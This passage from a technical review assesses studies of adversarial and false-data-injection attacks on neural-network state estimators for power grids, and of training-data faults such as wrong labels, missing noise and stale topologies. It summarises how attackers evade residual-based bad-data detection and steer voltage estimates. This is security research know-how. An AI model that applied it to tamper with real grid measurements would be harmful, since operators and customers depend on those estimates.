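Liu and Shu gave the first demonstration, on IEEE test systems with 9, 14 and 30 buses. They varied the loads between 80% and 120% of their standard values, calculated the state for each case, and added noise spanning the full ±2% error that the meter standard allows to the readings. For each system, they trained a network on 10,000 pairs of readings and states and tested it on another 1,000. They called an estimate accurate if no voltage magnitude was off by more than 1% and no phase angle by more than 5%.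 Without an attack, the magnitudes stayed within their limit in every case and the angles in 96% to 99% of cases.

The attacker knew both the grid and the network, but could alter only 5%, 10% or 20% of the meters, by at most 2%, 5% or 10% each, and had to pass the residual test. An attack succeeded if it shifted a magnitude by more than 1% or an angle by more than 5%. When the attacker could choose which meters to alter, changing 10% of them by up to 10% each succeeded in about 80% of cases. On the 14-bus system, every combination of limits gave a 100% success rate, even when the attacker altered only 5% of the meters by at most 2% each, which is no more than the error allowed for an unaltered meter. Finding an attack took less than three seconds, which fits within a five-second SCADA cycle.

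An attack that succeeds by this definition may still cause only a small error, especially for an angle close to zero, where 5% is negligible. Liu and Shu also found that their attack typically shifted a single phase angle and left the other estimates unchanged. When they allowed larger changes to the meters, the attack seldom made changes above 10%, because larger ones would have failed the residual test. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker who controls a few meters can push an estimate out of tolerance, but it does not show that an operator would then make a harmful decision.

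On the 30-bus system, an attacker with access to 20% of the meters did less damage than one with access to 10%. Liu and Shu suggest that the larger search needed more attempts than they gave it. The network itself can't explain the result, since an attacker can always leave the extra meters alone. If Liu and Shu are right, their success rates are minimums, and an attacker who made more attempts with the same access could do better. A few meters appeared in the attacks far more often than the rest, so a utility with a limited budget could protect those first.

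### A distribution feeder and an attacker without the model

In 2023, Afrin and Ardakanian attacked estimators for a distribution grid, in most tests without letting the attacker see the estimator's weights. They simulated a 33-bus medium-voltage feeder that supplies low-voltage networks, with loads based on a year of records from 390 US apartments. The estimator's 210 inputs were active and reactive power on each phase at 32 buses, summed from smart meters, and voltage magnitudes from PMUs at six buses. It estimated voltage magnitudes and angles at the other 27 buses. They trained it on 17,280 samples from the first half of each month, tested it on 3,456 samples from three days in each month, and trained the attacker's surrogate models on the remaining days.

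They tested three estimators. The main target was a stacked residual network, which combines the outputs of three deep networks. They chose it partly because earlier work had found such combinations harder to attack. The second was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters along the list of readings. The third was a nearest-neighbor estimator, which finds the most similar readings in its training data and uses the corresponding states. They ran the plain gradient-sign attack against each estimator, as well as a selective version that leaves alone the readings that hardly vary over a day. The ranges below cover several surrogate models and, for the two neural networks, a white-box attack.

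| Estimator | RMSE on clean data | RMSE, plain attack | RMSE, selective attack | Correct voltage-limit checks, clean | Correct voltage-limit checks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked residual network | 0.00003 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.22 to 1.02 | 99.99% | 36% to 80% |
| Convolutional network | 0.003 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 97.16% | 62% to 81% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.0008 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.23 | 99.49% | 31% to 88% |

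The stacked network was the most accurate of the three on clean data and had the largest errors under attack, which may be a sign of overfitting. Its error grew by a factor of at least 4,000, while the convolutional network's grew by a factor of between 10 and 17. The RMSE of 1.02 came from a white-box attack, and the largest RMSE under a black-box attack was 0.70.

These RMSE values combine voltage magnitudes and phase angles. If they are in per unit and radians, which seems likely, an RMSE of 1.02 means typical errors as large as the nominal voltage, and no operator would believe such an estimate. The convolutional network's 0.05 may be more dangerous, because a voltage that is wrong by 0.05 p.u. still looks ordinary, even though the error is enough to move a bus's estimated voltage from the middle of a ±5% band to its edge.

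The nearest-neighbor result is the study's best evidence that attacks transfer between models. That estimator has no weights and no useful gradient, but changes crafted on neural networks still raised its error by a factor of about 40 to 290. But the choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. Under the plain attack, the stacked network's RMSE was 0.12 with one surrogate and 0.31 with another, and an attacker who can't measure the result would not know which to pick.

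### A residual test that was easy to pass

Afrin and Ardakanian report that their attacks passed the residual test at least 95% of the time. That figure depends on how they scaled the residuals. The standard test divides each residual by the meter's typical error, but they divided it by the reading's typical variation over a day. Household demand varies between night and evening by far more than a meter's typical error, so their test tolerated very large residuals.

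In the two-bus grid, suppose the flow and the injection each vary over the day with a standard deviation of 0.3 p.u., while the meters have a typical error of 0.02 p.u. Using 0.3 instead of 0.02 in the test divides the test statistic by 225. The statistic for the faulty flow meter then falls from 50 to 0.22, so the test raises no alarm even though the meter is wrong by ten times its typical error.

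They also chose the sizes of the two attacks, 0.11 and 0.3, so that at least 95% of the altered samples would pass. They applied the same number to every altered reading, without relating it to the meters' accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much damage the attacks could do while passing a properly weighted test. Liu and Shu did use the standard weighting, and the errors they describe are much smaller, but the comparison is loose because the grids and estimators differ.

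### From wrong estimates to wrong control actions

Afrin and Ardakanian checked 27 unmetered buses in 3,456 test samples for violations of ±5% voltage limits. Of the resulting 93,312 cases, 25% were real violations. On clean data, the stacked network classified practically all cases correctly. Under the plain black-box attack, it raised false alarms in 24% of the healthy cases and missed 8% of the violations. Under the selective attack, these rates were 27% and 33%.

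Always answering "no violation" would be correct in 75% of these cases. The stacked network was slightly more accurate than that under the plain attack, at 80%, but less accurate under the selective attack, at 71%. With other surrogates, its accuracy fell as low as 36%.

RMSE was a poor guide to this kind of harm. Two black-box attacks on the stacked network produced the same RMSE of 0.23, but one left 73% of the checks correct and the other only 46%. A large error that makes an already low voltage look even lower does not change the result of a check, but a much smaller one can if the voltage is near the limit. A buyer assessing an attack's effect on operations needs the rates of missed and false alarms as well as the average error.

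Afrin and Ardakanian simulated one day of automatic voltage control to see how a controller would respond to the false estimates. A transformer with adjustable taps raised or lowered the voltage in steps whenever the estimated voltage at bus 6, which had no voltage meter, left the ±5% band. If the residual test raised an alarm, the controller used the last estimate that had passed.

| Condition | Unnecessary tap changes in a day | Voltage violations caused by the attack |
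|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Plain attack | 13 | 0 |
| Selective attack | 74 | 23 |

Without an attack, the transformer changed taps once, at 6:45 a.m., to correct a genuinely low voltage. The attacks began at 7:15. If each violation lasted one fifteen-minute interval, the selective attack kept bus 6 outside its limits for nearly six hours. The unnecessary tap changes would also wear out the equipment sooner.

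This is the study's most useful result for a grid operator because it shows how the error affects the customer's voltage. But it covers only one day, one transformer and one simple rule, and it relies on the same lenient residual test. A cap on daily tap changes would have limited the wear. A voltage meter at bus 6 would have made the estimate unnecessary there, although an attacker who can rewrite every reading could falsify that meter too.

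### Comparing crafted changes with random noise

Afrin and Ardakanian did not test random changes of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the error came from crafting the changes and how much from their size. As a rough guide, the linear calculation in the previous section implies that a crafted change to 210 readings can do at most √210, or about 14.5, times as much harm to a linear estimator as random noise of the same size. If the stacked network behaved roughly linearly, random noise the size of the mildest attack would have produced an RMSE of at least 0.008, over 250 times the network's error on clean data.

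The network may therefore have been fragile even to ordinary disturbances. Its training may explain this, since Afrin and Ardakanian describe adding noise to the apartments' loads to create more variety, but not to the meter readings. The clean RMSE of 0.00003 is far below the error of ordinary voltage meters, so the network could hardly match it on a real feeder.

Hou and colleagues did compare crafted changes with noise, using the 39-bus system and the 10,000 simulated samples described earlier. They produced the changes with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates disturbances, and the other is trained to distinguish the altered readings from real ones. Training continues until the second network can no longer do so.

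| Input | MAE, voltage magnitude (rescaled) | MAE, phase angle (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean readings | 0.0177 | 0.0188 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.0229 | 0.0237 |
| Generated disturbances | 0.1038 | 0.1058 |

The generated disturbances caused about 4.5 times as much error as the noise. Hou and colleagues conclude that the generated disturbances are more effective, but they do not show that the two kinds were equal in size. If the generated ones were several times larger, their size alone could explain the difference. The published training objective also rewards the generator only for making realistic samples, not for increasing the estimator's error. It is therefore unclear why its disturbances would be especially harmful, unless they are large or resemble real but different operating conditions.

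The practical size of the error is also uncertain. The clean MAE was 0.59% of the measurement range, so the attacked MAE of 0.1038, about six times larger, is about 3.5% of that range. If the voltages in the data ran from 0.9 to 1.1 p.u., that would be an average error of only 0.007 p.u.

The paper opens with a reasonable warning that learned estimators depend heavily on the quality of their samples and that tampering during training can make their estimates wrong. But the experiment alters the inputs of an already trained model, so it provides no evidence about how faults in the training data affect robustness.

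### Steering the error in a chosen direction

In 2024, Afrin and Ardakanian tried to control the direction of the error on the same feeder and stacked network. The classical a = Hc attack failed to do this, as described in the previous section, and so did their targeted gradient-sign attack when it relied on a surrogate convolutional network. They could push most of the estimates upward only with white-box access.

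Even the white-box attacker controlled only the direction in which the estimates moved. Afrin and Ardakanian's attack aimed for voltages of 1.03 to 1.04 p.u., but larger changes to the readings pushed some estimates to around 1.15 p.u. The size of those changes mainly determined how far the estimates moved.

Afrin and Ardakanian report these results as histograms of estimated voltage divided by true voltage, without the alarm rates or control simulation included in the 2023 study. They note that larger changes are easier to detect, but leave the trade-off to future work. Their finding that steering requires white-box access is based on a single surrogate model. Their earlier results showed how much the choice of surrogate matters, so another one might have worked better.

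Hou and colleagues report more success with a conditional generative adversarial network (CGAN), in which the attacker adds a label for the desired result, such as a voltage above 1.05 p.u. or below 0.95 p.u. In their examples, disturbances smaller than 0.01 pushed the highest voltage estimate to 1.0614 p.u. and the lowest to 0.9479 p.u. Both values are just outside the limits, but an automatic controller might still act on them.

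The average errors that Hou and colleagues report for this attack can't be in per unit. They give an MAE of 0.508 for the upward attack, but the highest estimate was 1.0614 and the true voltages were in the normal range, so no upward error could have been much larger than 0.11 p.u. The MAE of 0.2531 for the downward attack has the same problem. They divide these figures by normal prediction errors of about 0.005 to conclude that the attacks multiplied the error by 100 and 46. Those multiples are meaningless unless both numbers in each ratio are on the same scale.

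Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include several authors of the earlier paper. In a later journal paper, *A CGAN-based adversarial attack method for data-driven state estimation*, they report that an attacker can steer the estimate with access only to grid measurements and no prior knowledge of the system. They also report that the attack evades bad-data detection and compares well with older methods. The abstract gives no error figures, grid size or details of the detection test, so it does not answer the questions about the earlier experiment.

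Their conclusion appears to contradict Afrin and Ardakanian's, but the choice of inputs may explain the difference. Hou and colleagues' estimator takes a voltage magnitude reading from every bus and returns a voltage magnitude for every bus. An attacker can make a voltage appear higher by raising its reading, because the estimate from any reasonably accurate estimator will rise with it to some extent. Afrin and Ardakanian tried to shift the estimated voltages at buses with no voltage meter, which requires knowing how the estimator infers them from other readings. If Wang and colleagues kept the earlier paper's inputs, their attacker had an easier task.

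### Attacks that ignore the network

Some recent studies test learned estimators with false readings that are not tailored to the estimator, the simplest being random changes. *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a test of robustness to cyberattacks that adds noise and a constant bias to at most 6% of the measurements, chosen at random. This is a useful test for faulty sensors, but a deliberate attacker with the same access could do at least as much damage, so a good result gives only an upper bound on security.

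In *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025) falsified the active and reactive power readings at one bus by 10%, 20% and 30%. They compared an ordinary neural network with a physics-informed one, whose training penalizes outputs that violate the power-flow equations. Under attack, the physics-informed network's average error was up to 93% lower than the ordinary network's on the 14-bus system and up to 76% lower on the 118-bus system. On the larger system, however, its error was already about 83% lower in normal operation, so the attack did not widen the gap there. Much of the advantage probably came from better accuracy overall.

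The following year, the same group tested a far more capable attacker in *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026). The attacker had a model of the 118-bus grid and controlled the readings in a zone of 10 to 16 buses. It looked for the false state that was furthest from the true one but would still produce plausible-looking readings, changing power injections by up to 75% in the basic version. The targets were three physics-informed networks trained on 14,822 clean samples, which differed in how training balanced the data against the physics.

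For the network with the best balance, the MAE over all voltages and angles ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0105, depending on the zone and the attack. For the other two, it ranged from 0.0047 to 0.052. The tables don't list errors on clean data beside these values, so readers can't tell how much of each error the attack caused. The averages cover all 118 buses, although the attacker altered at most 16. If the errors stayed inside the attacked zone, the average error there was 7 to 12 times the reported average.

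A stricter version of the attack, which also had to reproduce the normal pattern of residuals, led to larger errors, with the three networks' averages rising by 71%, 125% and 177%. The extra restriction could increase the errors because the attacker maximized the distance between the true and false states in the grid model, without reference to the networks. If the attacker had maximized the networks' error directly, a restriction could not have increased it. As with Liu and Shu's 30-bus result, the figures are therefore not the worst that an attacker could achieve.

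Deciding what counts as an error in these tests is also difficult. In both studies by Falas and colleagues, the network's only inputs are the active and reactive power injected at each bus. A grid with n buses has 2n such readings and 2n − 1 unknowns, so the readings have almost no redundancy, and nearly any plausible set of them fits some state. A perfect estimator would output the false state that fits the altered readings, and the tests would count this as an error. A network can score better by giving less weight to its readings and staying close to states that were common in training. That helps during an attack but would also make the network slow to recognize a real emergency.

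### Simulated grids, small systems and generous access

Despite their differences, the main experiments have similar limitations.

| Study | Largest grid | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shu | 30 buses | Grid, network and alarm limit | 5% to 20% of meters |
| Afrin and Ardakanian, 2023 | 33 buses | Readings and estimates, or the full network | All readings, or those that vary most |
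| Afrin and Ardakanian, 2024 | 33 buses | Readings and estimates, or the full network | All readings |
| Hou and colleagues | 39 buses | A set of sample readings | Readings at every bus |
| Falas and colleagues, 2025 | 118 buses | Nothing about the network | Power readings at one bus |
| Falas and colleagues, 2026 | 118 buses | Grid model | Readings in a zone of 10 to 16 buses |

All of these grids are simulated, so the researchers know the true state and can measure errors precisely. But training on readings that follow the simulator's equations too closely may leave a network unusually fragile. On the other hand, simulated tests leave out errors in line data, late readings and unrecorded switching, any of which could help hide an attack.

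The effect of grid size is also uncertain. More inputs let an attacker combine more small changes, so tests on 30 or 40 buses could understate the danger to a large network. But a real attacker would probably control a smaller share of the meters in a large network, and the unaltered readings would limit the damage. Liu and Shu varied the number of meters under the attacker's control, but only on grids of at most 30 buses. Afrin and Ardakanian list attacks with access to only some sensors as future work.

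It is also unclear how much these results depend on the particular networks tested. Liu and Shu repeated each attack experiment ten times, but used one trained network for each grid. Robustness could vary between training runs as much as accuracy did in Oberließen's field test. If so, an attack's success rate against one network would poorly predict its success rate against another trained on the same data.

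## Which faults in the training data weaken a learned estimator?

Faults in the training data can make a learned estimator inaccurate, vulnerable to attack, or both. If the examples come from wrong line data or an old grid layout, the network learns a false relation between readings and states, and its estimates are wrong even without an attack. If the examples leave out meter noise or whole operating conditions, part of the network's response is arbitrary, which an attacker can exploit. Most studies of these faults measure accuracy on unaltered readings, so the evidence on attacks is indirect.

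### Every label is computed

No instrument records the state of a whole grid. Hou and colleagues note that SCADA systems cannot measure phase angles, so operators have to calculate them. PMUs can measure phase angles, but they cover only some buses and also have errors. Every training label is therefore calculated, and contains the errors of that calculation.

*Time-Synchronized Full System State Estimation Considering Practical Implementation Challenges* (2022) describes the two usual sources of training labels. A developer can choose loads, solve the power-flow equations and use the resulting voltages as labels, which requires a grid model with correct line data. The developer can also reuse past results from the operator's existing state estimator. This avoids building a grid model for training, but the existing estimator relies on one too, and any errors in that model pass into the labels.

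Simulated labels are exact for the simulated grid, which may differ from the real one. If the simulator for the two-bus grid uses a reactance of 0.12 instead of 0.10, it labels a flow of 1.0 with an angle of −0.12 rad, and the network learns to report angles that are 20% too large. Test data from the same simulator contain the same mistake, so the test error is zero. A residual test with the same line data also misses the mistake, because an angle of −0.12 rad implies a flow of 0.12/0.12 = 1.0, which matches the meter reading. WLS would make the same error, but an engineer could correct it by editing one number, whereas the network needs new labels and retraining.

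Labels from an existing estimator can preserve errors from old meter faults. If the flow meter read 0.05 too high throughout the training period, every WLS label is off by −0.0025 rad. A network that takes the same two readings as inputs learns the WLS formula, so the offset disappears from its estimates once someone repairs the meter. A network that takes its inputs from separate PMUs learns the offset as part of the grid's behavior and keeps it after the repair. Random label errors do less harm because they average out over many examples, unless the network memorizes them.

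Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems*, try to keep faulty SCADA records out of the labels. They use the records only to learn how each load varies, then draw new loads from those distributions and solve the power-flow equations for each draw. Their conclusion that reasonable errors in the records do not affect the estimator is too strong. The method guarantees that each label is consistent with its loads, but a meter that reads 10% high still produces a training set with loads that are 10% too high, and the line data still have to be correct. Sadric and colleagues write that even the layout of a distribution grid is often not reliably known, and that no simulator comes close to capturing consumer behavior, weather, machine dynamics and protection systems together.

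None of the recent studies discussed here varies label quality directly. In the closest experiment, Azam and colleagues introduced errors into the grid model of a 43-bus low-voltage feeder after training. Changing each line's resistance and reactance by up to 20% had a negligible effect on voltage estimates, but assigning five of the feeder's seven single-phase customers to the wrong phase raised the median voltage error by a factor of up to 4.6, to 0.33 V. This suggests that a developer should check phase records before refining cable data. However, the line errors were independent and could partly cancel along the feeder, whereas a database with the wrong cable type for a whole street would shift every line the same way. The estimator also used the grid model while running, so the result may not apply to a neural network that gets information about the grid only through its labels.

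Even with perfect labels, a network can estimate voltages accurately and line loading poorly. On the same feeder, Azam and colleagues trained a purely data-driven network on the true simulated states. They call it an optimistic reference because real low-voltage grids have no such labels. Its voltage errors were 0.0011 to 0.0015 p.u., about a fifth or less of those of WLS, but its RMSE for line loading was 86% to 90%, against about 3% for WLS. Line loading depends on the small voltage differences between neighboring buses, and a loss function that penalizes each voltage error separately puts little weight on those differences.

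### A grid that has changed

The line in the two-bus grid could be two parallel lines, each with reactance 0.2. If one trips, the reactance between the buses doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Customers at bus 2 still draw 1.0, so both meters read the same as before. The true angle is now −0.2 rad, but an estimator trained before the change still outputs −0.1 rad. This error is five times the error that false data injection caused in the earlier example. The residual test raises no alarm if it still uses the old reactance.

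Adding examples of both layouts to the training set is not enough, because the readings are identical and a network trained on squared error outputs the average of the two angles. If the layouts are equally common in training, it outputs −0.15 rad, which is wrong by 0.05 rad in both cases. The network needs an input that distinguishes the layouts, such as the status of the circuit breaker or a PMU angle at bus 2. The old estimator has not become more fragile, though, because its weights are unchanged.

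Layout changes are common even in transmission. Moshtagh and colleagues examined six months of records from a utility in the eastern United States and found that the number of branches in service changed by about two, on average, between consecutive snapshots. They then trained estimators on the intact 118-bus system and opened five of its most heavily loaded lines, one at a time. The errors of an ordinary neural network rose markedly, and rose further when two or three lines were open at once. A *graph neural network*, which takes the grid's connections as an input and passes information along them, was much less affected. But it can only use changes that the operator has recorded, so an unrecorded change could still cause errors.

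In *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems*, Elsherif, Azimian and Pal (2026) measured how much switching harms a learned estimator's accuracy and how much retraining is needed to restore it. Their 240-node model of a distribution system in the US Midwest has nine switches and 84 possible layouts. They trained two neural networks, one for magnitudes and one for angles, on 36,000 simulated cases of the original layout, with readings from eight synchronized devices. After each of three switching operations, they compared the old networks with versions fine-tuned on 3,600 cases of the new layout.

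| Condition | Magnitude error | Angle error | Training time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 0.015% | 0.010° | 16 to 25 minutes |
| New layout, no further training | 0.072% to 0.090% | up to 0.098° | None |
| New layout, after fine-tuning | 0.025% to 0.027% | 0.018° to 0.020° | 27 to 44 seconds |

Without retraining, the magnitude error grew five- or sixfold to 0.09%, which is still smaller than the error of many voltage meters. The relative increase can look alarming because the starting point is an idealized simulation. Fine-tuning did not fully restore the original accuracy. When the grid returned to its first layout, the magnitude error settled at 0.025%, compared with 0.015% originally. The process depends on another network to recognize the new layout, and that network can only choose among the 84 layouts in its training data, which would not include one created by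 a temporary cable laid during repairs.

Training an estimator on an old grid layout is sometimes harmless. In one set of tests in *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (2026), the only live reading was the power entering the feeder. An ordinary neural network trained on the original layout did as well as a retrained one in 11 of 14 settings and slightly better in the other three, probably because the tests estimated power in kilowatts. Similarly, in the two-bus grid, the power at bus 2 was 1.0 both before and after the line tripped, and only the angle changed. Whether an operator needs to retrain therefore depends on which quantity the estimator reports.

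### Operating conditions that are rare or missing

Training on squared error favors common conditions. If a network is exact in 99% of cases but wrong by 0.05 p.u. in the remaining 1%, when load is heaviest, its RMSE is only 0.005 p.u., so the heavy-load errors add little to the loss that training minimizes.

Conditions that never occur in training are worse, because there the network has to extrapolate. Under the AC equations, with both voltages at 1.0 p.u., the flow in the two-bus grid is sin(θ₁ − θ₂)/0.1. This relation is almost linear near a flow of 1.0, and a network trained there would probably extrapolate linearly. At a flow of 8.0 it would estimate −0.80 rad when the true angle is −0.93 rad, understating the angle as the transmission line approached its theoretical limit of 10 p.u.

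Developers can unintentionally remove such cases by sampling loads independently. Elsherif and colleagues fitted a separate distribution to each of 193 loads for each hour and sampled them this way. If 193 equal loads each vary independently by 30%, their total varies by only about 2%, because increases and decreases cancel. On a cold evening, real households raise their demand together, and the total could rise by 30%. A training set built from independent draws would contain almost no such evenings, however many samples it had.

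Azam and colleagues tested this kind of shift on a 14-bus grid by multiplying all loads by up to 1.5. The data-driven network's errors grew and became more spread out, while those of WLS stayed relatively stable. In another test, they added solar systems at buses that had no load or generation during training. As in the RMSE example, the damage showed in the worst cases. The median voltage error of their hybrid estimator hardly changed, but with three new systems, the 99th percentile on one phase rose from 0.32 V to 0.84 V.

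More samples help only if they add information. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* (2026) compares three synthetic national grids with some load readings missing. Reaching an error of 1% took about 110,000 training samples on the Swiss grid, but only about 1,400 on the Spanish and German ones. With five or ten loads missing, the Swiss results were poor and did not improve with more data, presumably because the remaining readings did not determine the state.

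Older work is more optimistic about small training sets. In *Robust and Fast Data-Driven Power System State Estimator Using Graph Neural Networks* (2022), graph networks trained on as few as ten samples beat an approximate form of WLS on three of four grids. But the test used meter noise that the paper calls unrealistically high, which favors a network that defaults to typical states. *Scalability and Sample Efficiency Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) found signs of overfitting with small training sets, although test errors remained satisfactory.

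The hardest case is a grid that is absent from training. In *IP-GNO*, Kumar, Jhari and colleagues (2026) trained a graph-based network on a 33-bus feeder and applied it without retraining to four others, with 69 to 2,522 buses. Its average voltage error was 0.022 to 0.038 p.u., which was 8.7 to 41.1 times the error of the same design trained on the target grid. An average error of 0.038 p.u. is most of the deviation that a ±5% voltage band allows, and Kumar and colleagues reasonably describe the output as suitable for screening or as a first guess. Three of the four competing designs gave physically impossible results on at least one grid, and one of these three had an average error of 13.7 p.u.

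The network's inputs included the load at every bus and the electrical data of every line. A simple linear power-flow formula could also produce an estimate from that information, without training. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their network with such a formula.

### Meter noise that is absent or wrong

Noise-free training readings cannot rule out the fragile weights (0.95, 1.05) in the two-bus grid, which fit them as well as the balanced weights (−0.05, 0.05) do. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to the training inputs, while keeping the labels unchanged, adds a term to the expected squared error of a linear estimator:

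σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²

With σ = 0.02, the RMS error is 0.028 rad for the weights (0.95, 1.05) and 0.0014 rad for (−0.05, 0.05). The fragile fit's squared error is about 400 times larger, which now rules it out in training. Among all the weights that fit the noise-free data, (−0.05, 0.05) has the smallest sum of squares, so training with noisy inputs leads to the WLS answer without a grid model in the loss function.

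The noise has to be in the readings themselves. Afrin and Ardakanian varied only the loads, which changes the flow and the injection together, so the fragile fit still matches the data perfectly.

Training data whose noise differs in size from the real meter noise causes other errors. Suppose both meters have a true error of 0.02 and the load varies by 0.3 p.u. around its average. If the network is trained with noise of 0.1, its estimate changes by only about 95% of each real change in angle, because it treats part of the change as noise. When load is 0.6 p.u. above average, the error is about 0.003 rad, twice the typical error from meter noise.

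The relative noise levels assumed for the meters also matter. If the flow meter's error is actually 0.1 but training uses 0.02 for both meters, the network gives them equal weight and has a typical error of 0.0051 rad. Correct noise settings would reduce this to 0.0020 rad by shifting nearly all the weight to the better meter.

In field studies, meter errors often do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Moshtagh and colleagues compared estimators under Gaussian noise and under a mixture of two Gaussians with different means, both within the 1% error that the PMU standard allows. Under the mixture, the magnitude error rose from 0.270% to 0.492% for least squares, but only from 0.161% to 0.173% for an ordinary neural network and from 0.018% to 0.022% for their graph network.

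Comparisons between a neural network and weighted least squares (WLS) can favor the network if its training data has the same noise as the test data. Azam and colleagues used the same noise models for both. In their mixture model, both components have positive means, of 1.2 and 2.5 standard deviations, so meters tend to read high. A network can learn from its examples to subtract this bias, whereas WLS assumes that errors average zero. But if a technician recalibrated the meters, the network would still subtract the old bias, which would make its estimates less accurate.

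Elsherif and colleagues report results on non-Gaussian noise that are harder to interpret, because they give two different magnitude errors for mixture noise at night, 0.026% and 0.064%. They describe their networks as similarly accurate under Gaussian and mixture noise, but while the first figure equals the Gaussian result, the second is about two and a half times as large.

It can be a warning sign if an estimator's error hardly changes when noise is added to its inputs. Kumar and colleagues added noise of up to 30% to the load inputs of their trained network, and its error grew by less than 1%. They point out that the network may respond only weakly to loads. An accurate estimator should respond to a 30% change in load, since load largely determines the voltage drop. A network that always returned the average state would pass this test perfectly and be impossible to attack, but it would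 be useless to an operator.

### Missing and late readings

A training set assembled from archives is usually more complete than a live data feed. Elsherif and colleagues note that smart-meter data can arrive several hours late. An archive eventually contains all of those readings, matched by time, so a developer can train a network on inputs that the control room will not have when it needs an estimate.

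The network needs a number in place of each missing reading. If the software enters zero for a missing injection in the two-bus grid, the balanced estimator gives −0.05 rad instead of −0.1. A network can learn to compensate if it is trained with random gaps, but zero is a poor marker because it is also a real reading at a bus without load. A separate input that flags each gap distinguishes a missing reading from a real zero.

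Late readings make accurate meters disagree. Suppose the load has risen from 0.8 to 1.0 and the flow meter is current, but the injection meter is fifteen minutes behind. The readings are 1.0 and −0.8, and the true angle is −0.1 rad. The balanced estimator gives −0.09 rad, while the fragile one gives +0.11 rad, which has the wrong sign. If WLS computes the labels from such readings, the labels will be systematically too small in magnitude while load rises in the morning and too large while it falls at night.

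If the labels are correct but the injection readings are late, training instead shifts weight to the flow meter. This improves accuracy but makes the estimator depend more on one device. With weights of (−0.1, 0), an attacker who adds 0.2 to the flow reading moves the estimated angle by 0.02 rad, twice as far as with balanced weights.

PMUs need much tighter timing. On a 50 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees, over three times the angle in the two-bus example. Moshtagh et al. and Azam et al. both mention synchronization errors as a practical problem, but neither group tests how these errors affect training.

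Low meter coverage changes which network design works best. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) compared an ordinary network with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighboring bus. The tests used five German benchmark grids with 15 to 248 buses, a year of load profiles and random switching. With meters at 20% of buses, the ordinary network estimated voltage magnitudes more accurately on all five grids. On the 144-bus grid, its RMSE was 0.0007, against 0.0017 for the attention network. With meters at 90% of buses, the attention network was more accurate on that grid, with an RMSE of 0.0002 against 0.0005 for the ordinary network.

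The attention-based designs became more accurate than the ordinary network at about 60% coverage on the 99-bus grid, 70% on the 144-bus grid and 80% on the 248-bus grid. Yaniv and colleagues write that both designs were more accurate on every grid at 90% coverage, but they report an RMSE of 0.0032 for the standard attention design on the largest grid, against 0.0026 for the ordinary network. The attention-based designs probably do poorly at low coverage because most neighbors have no reading to pass on. This is a problem for distribution operators, whose grids change layout often enough to need a graph network but seldom have enough meters to support one.

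### Test sets that resemble the training set

Many of these faults go unnoticed because the test set shares them. Hou and colleagues use a random split, which is the most common design. It correctly measures how well a network handles more data of the same kind. But every test snapshot has the same line data, layout and range of loads as the training set, so the score doesn't measure how well the network handles a change in any of them.

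Time series contain near-duplicates because grid conditions usually change little in fifteen minutes. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of a year's fifteen-minute snapshots to training, 96% of the test snapshots have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set. A network could then score well on the test snapshots by matching them to similar training examples, even if it had learned little about the grid.

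Simulated scenarios can be related too. Kumar and colleagues generated 120 configurations of each grid with eight load scenarios apiece, and used 70% of the 960 cases for training. They do not state whether they kept each configuration's eight scenarios in the same set. If they split the cases individually, practically every test case shared a configuration with a training case. Keeping the eight scenarios together would prevent this.

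Other data splits are harder tests. *Graph Transfer Learning via Shared Latent Geometry* (2026), for example, splits its data by topology, with 1,000 training networks derived from the 33-bus system and 100 test networks of different structure and size. Yaniv and colleagues note that studies often omit this kind of test, although adapting to new layouts is a main argument for graph networks.

| Split | What the developer withholds from training | Fault that the test can reveal |
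|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual snapshots | Memorized examples, if there are no near-duplicates |
| Time | Whole weeks or seasons, preferably the latest | New habits, new equipment and drifting meters |
| Topology | Complete switching layouts | Dependence on familiar layouts |
| Load level | The heaviest or lightest conditions | Poor extrapolation |
| Grid | An entire network | Dependence on one feeder's size and line data |

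A time split is useful only if the data change over time. If simulated loads all come from one fixed distribution, later samples are no harder to estimate than earlier ones. A topology split can also mislead if the same load snapshots appear under both the training and test layouts, because the network may rely on loads it saw in training. A developer who expects both new layouts and heavier loads should withhold test cases that combine them, since a network may handle each change alone but fail when both occur.

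Researchers have not measured well how much a random split overstates a state estimator's accuracy. A direct test would train the same network on the same data and score it under several splits, but none of the studies discussed here does this. Elsherif and colleagues tested new layouts, and Kumar and colleagues tested new grids. Their results show how far the error can rise when test conditions differ from training conditions, but they come from different networks and grids. Splitting simulated data cannot reveal wrong line data, because the same simulator produces the labels for both the training and test sets. Detecting those errors requires field measurements, as in the hidden-meter test where Oberließen's network lost its advantage over WLS.

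Outside researchers can rarely run the comparison. Sadric and colleagues found that only a small fraction of papers on graph methods for power systems release their code, data or trained models. They recommend that benchmarks include fixed training, validation and test sets.

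## Does overfitting make an estimator easier to mislead?

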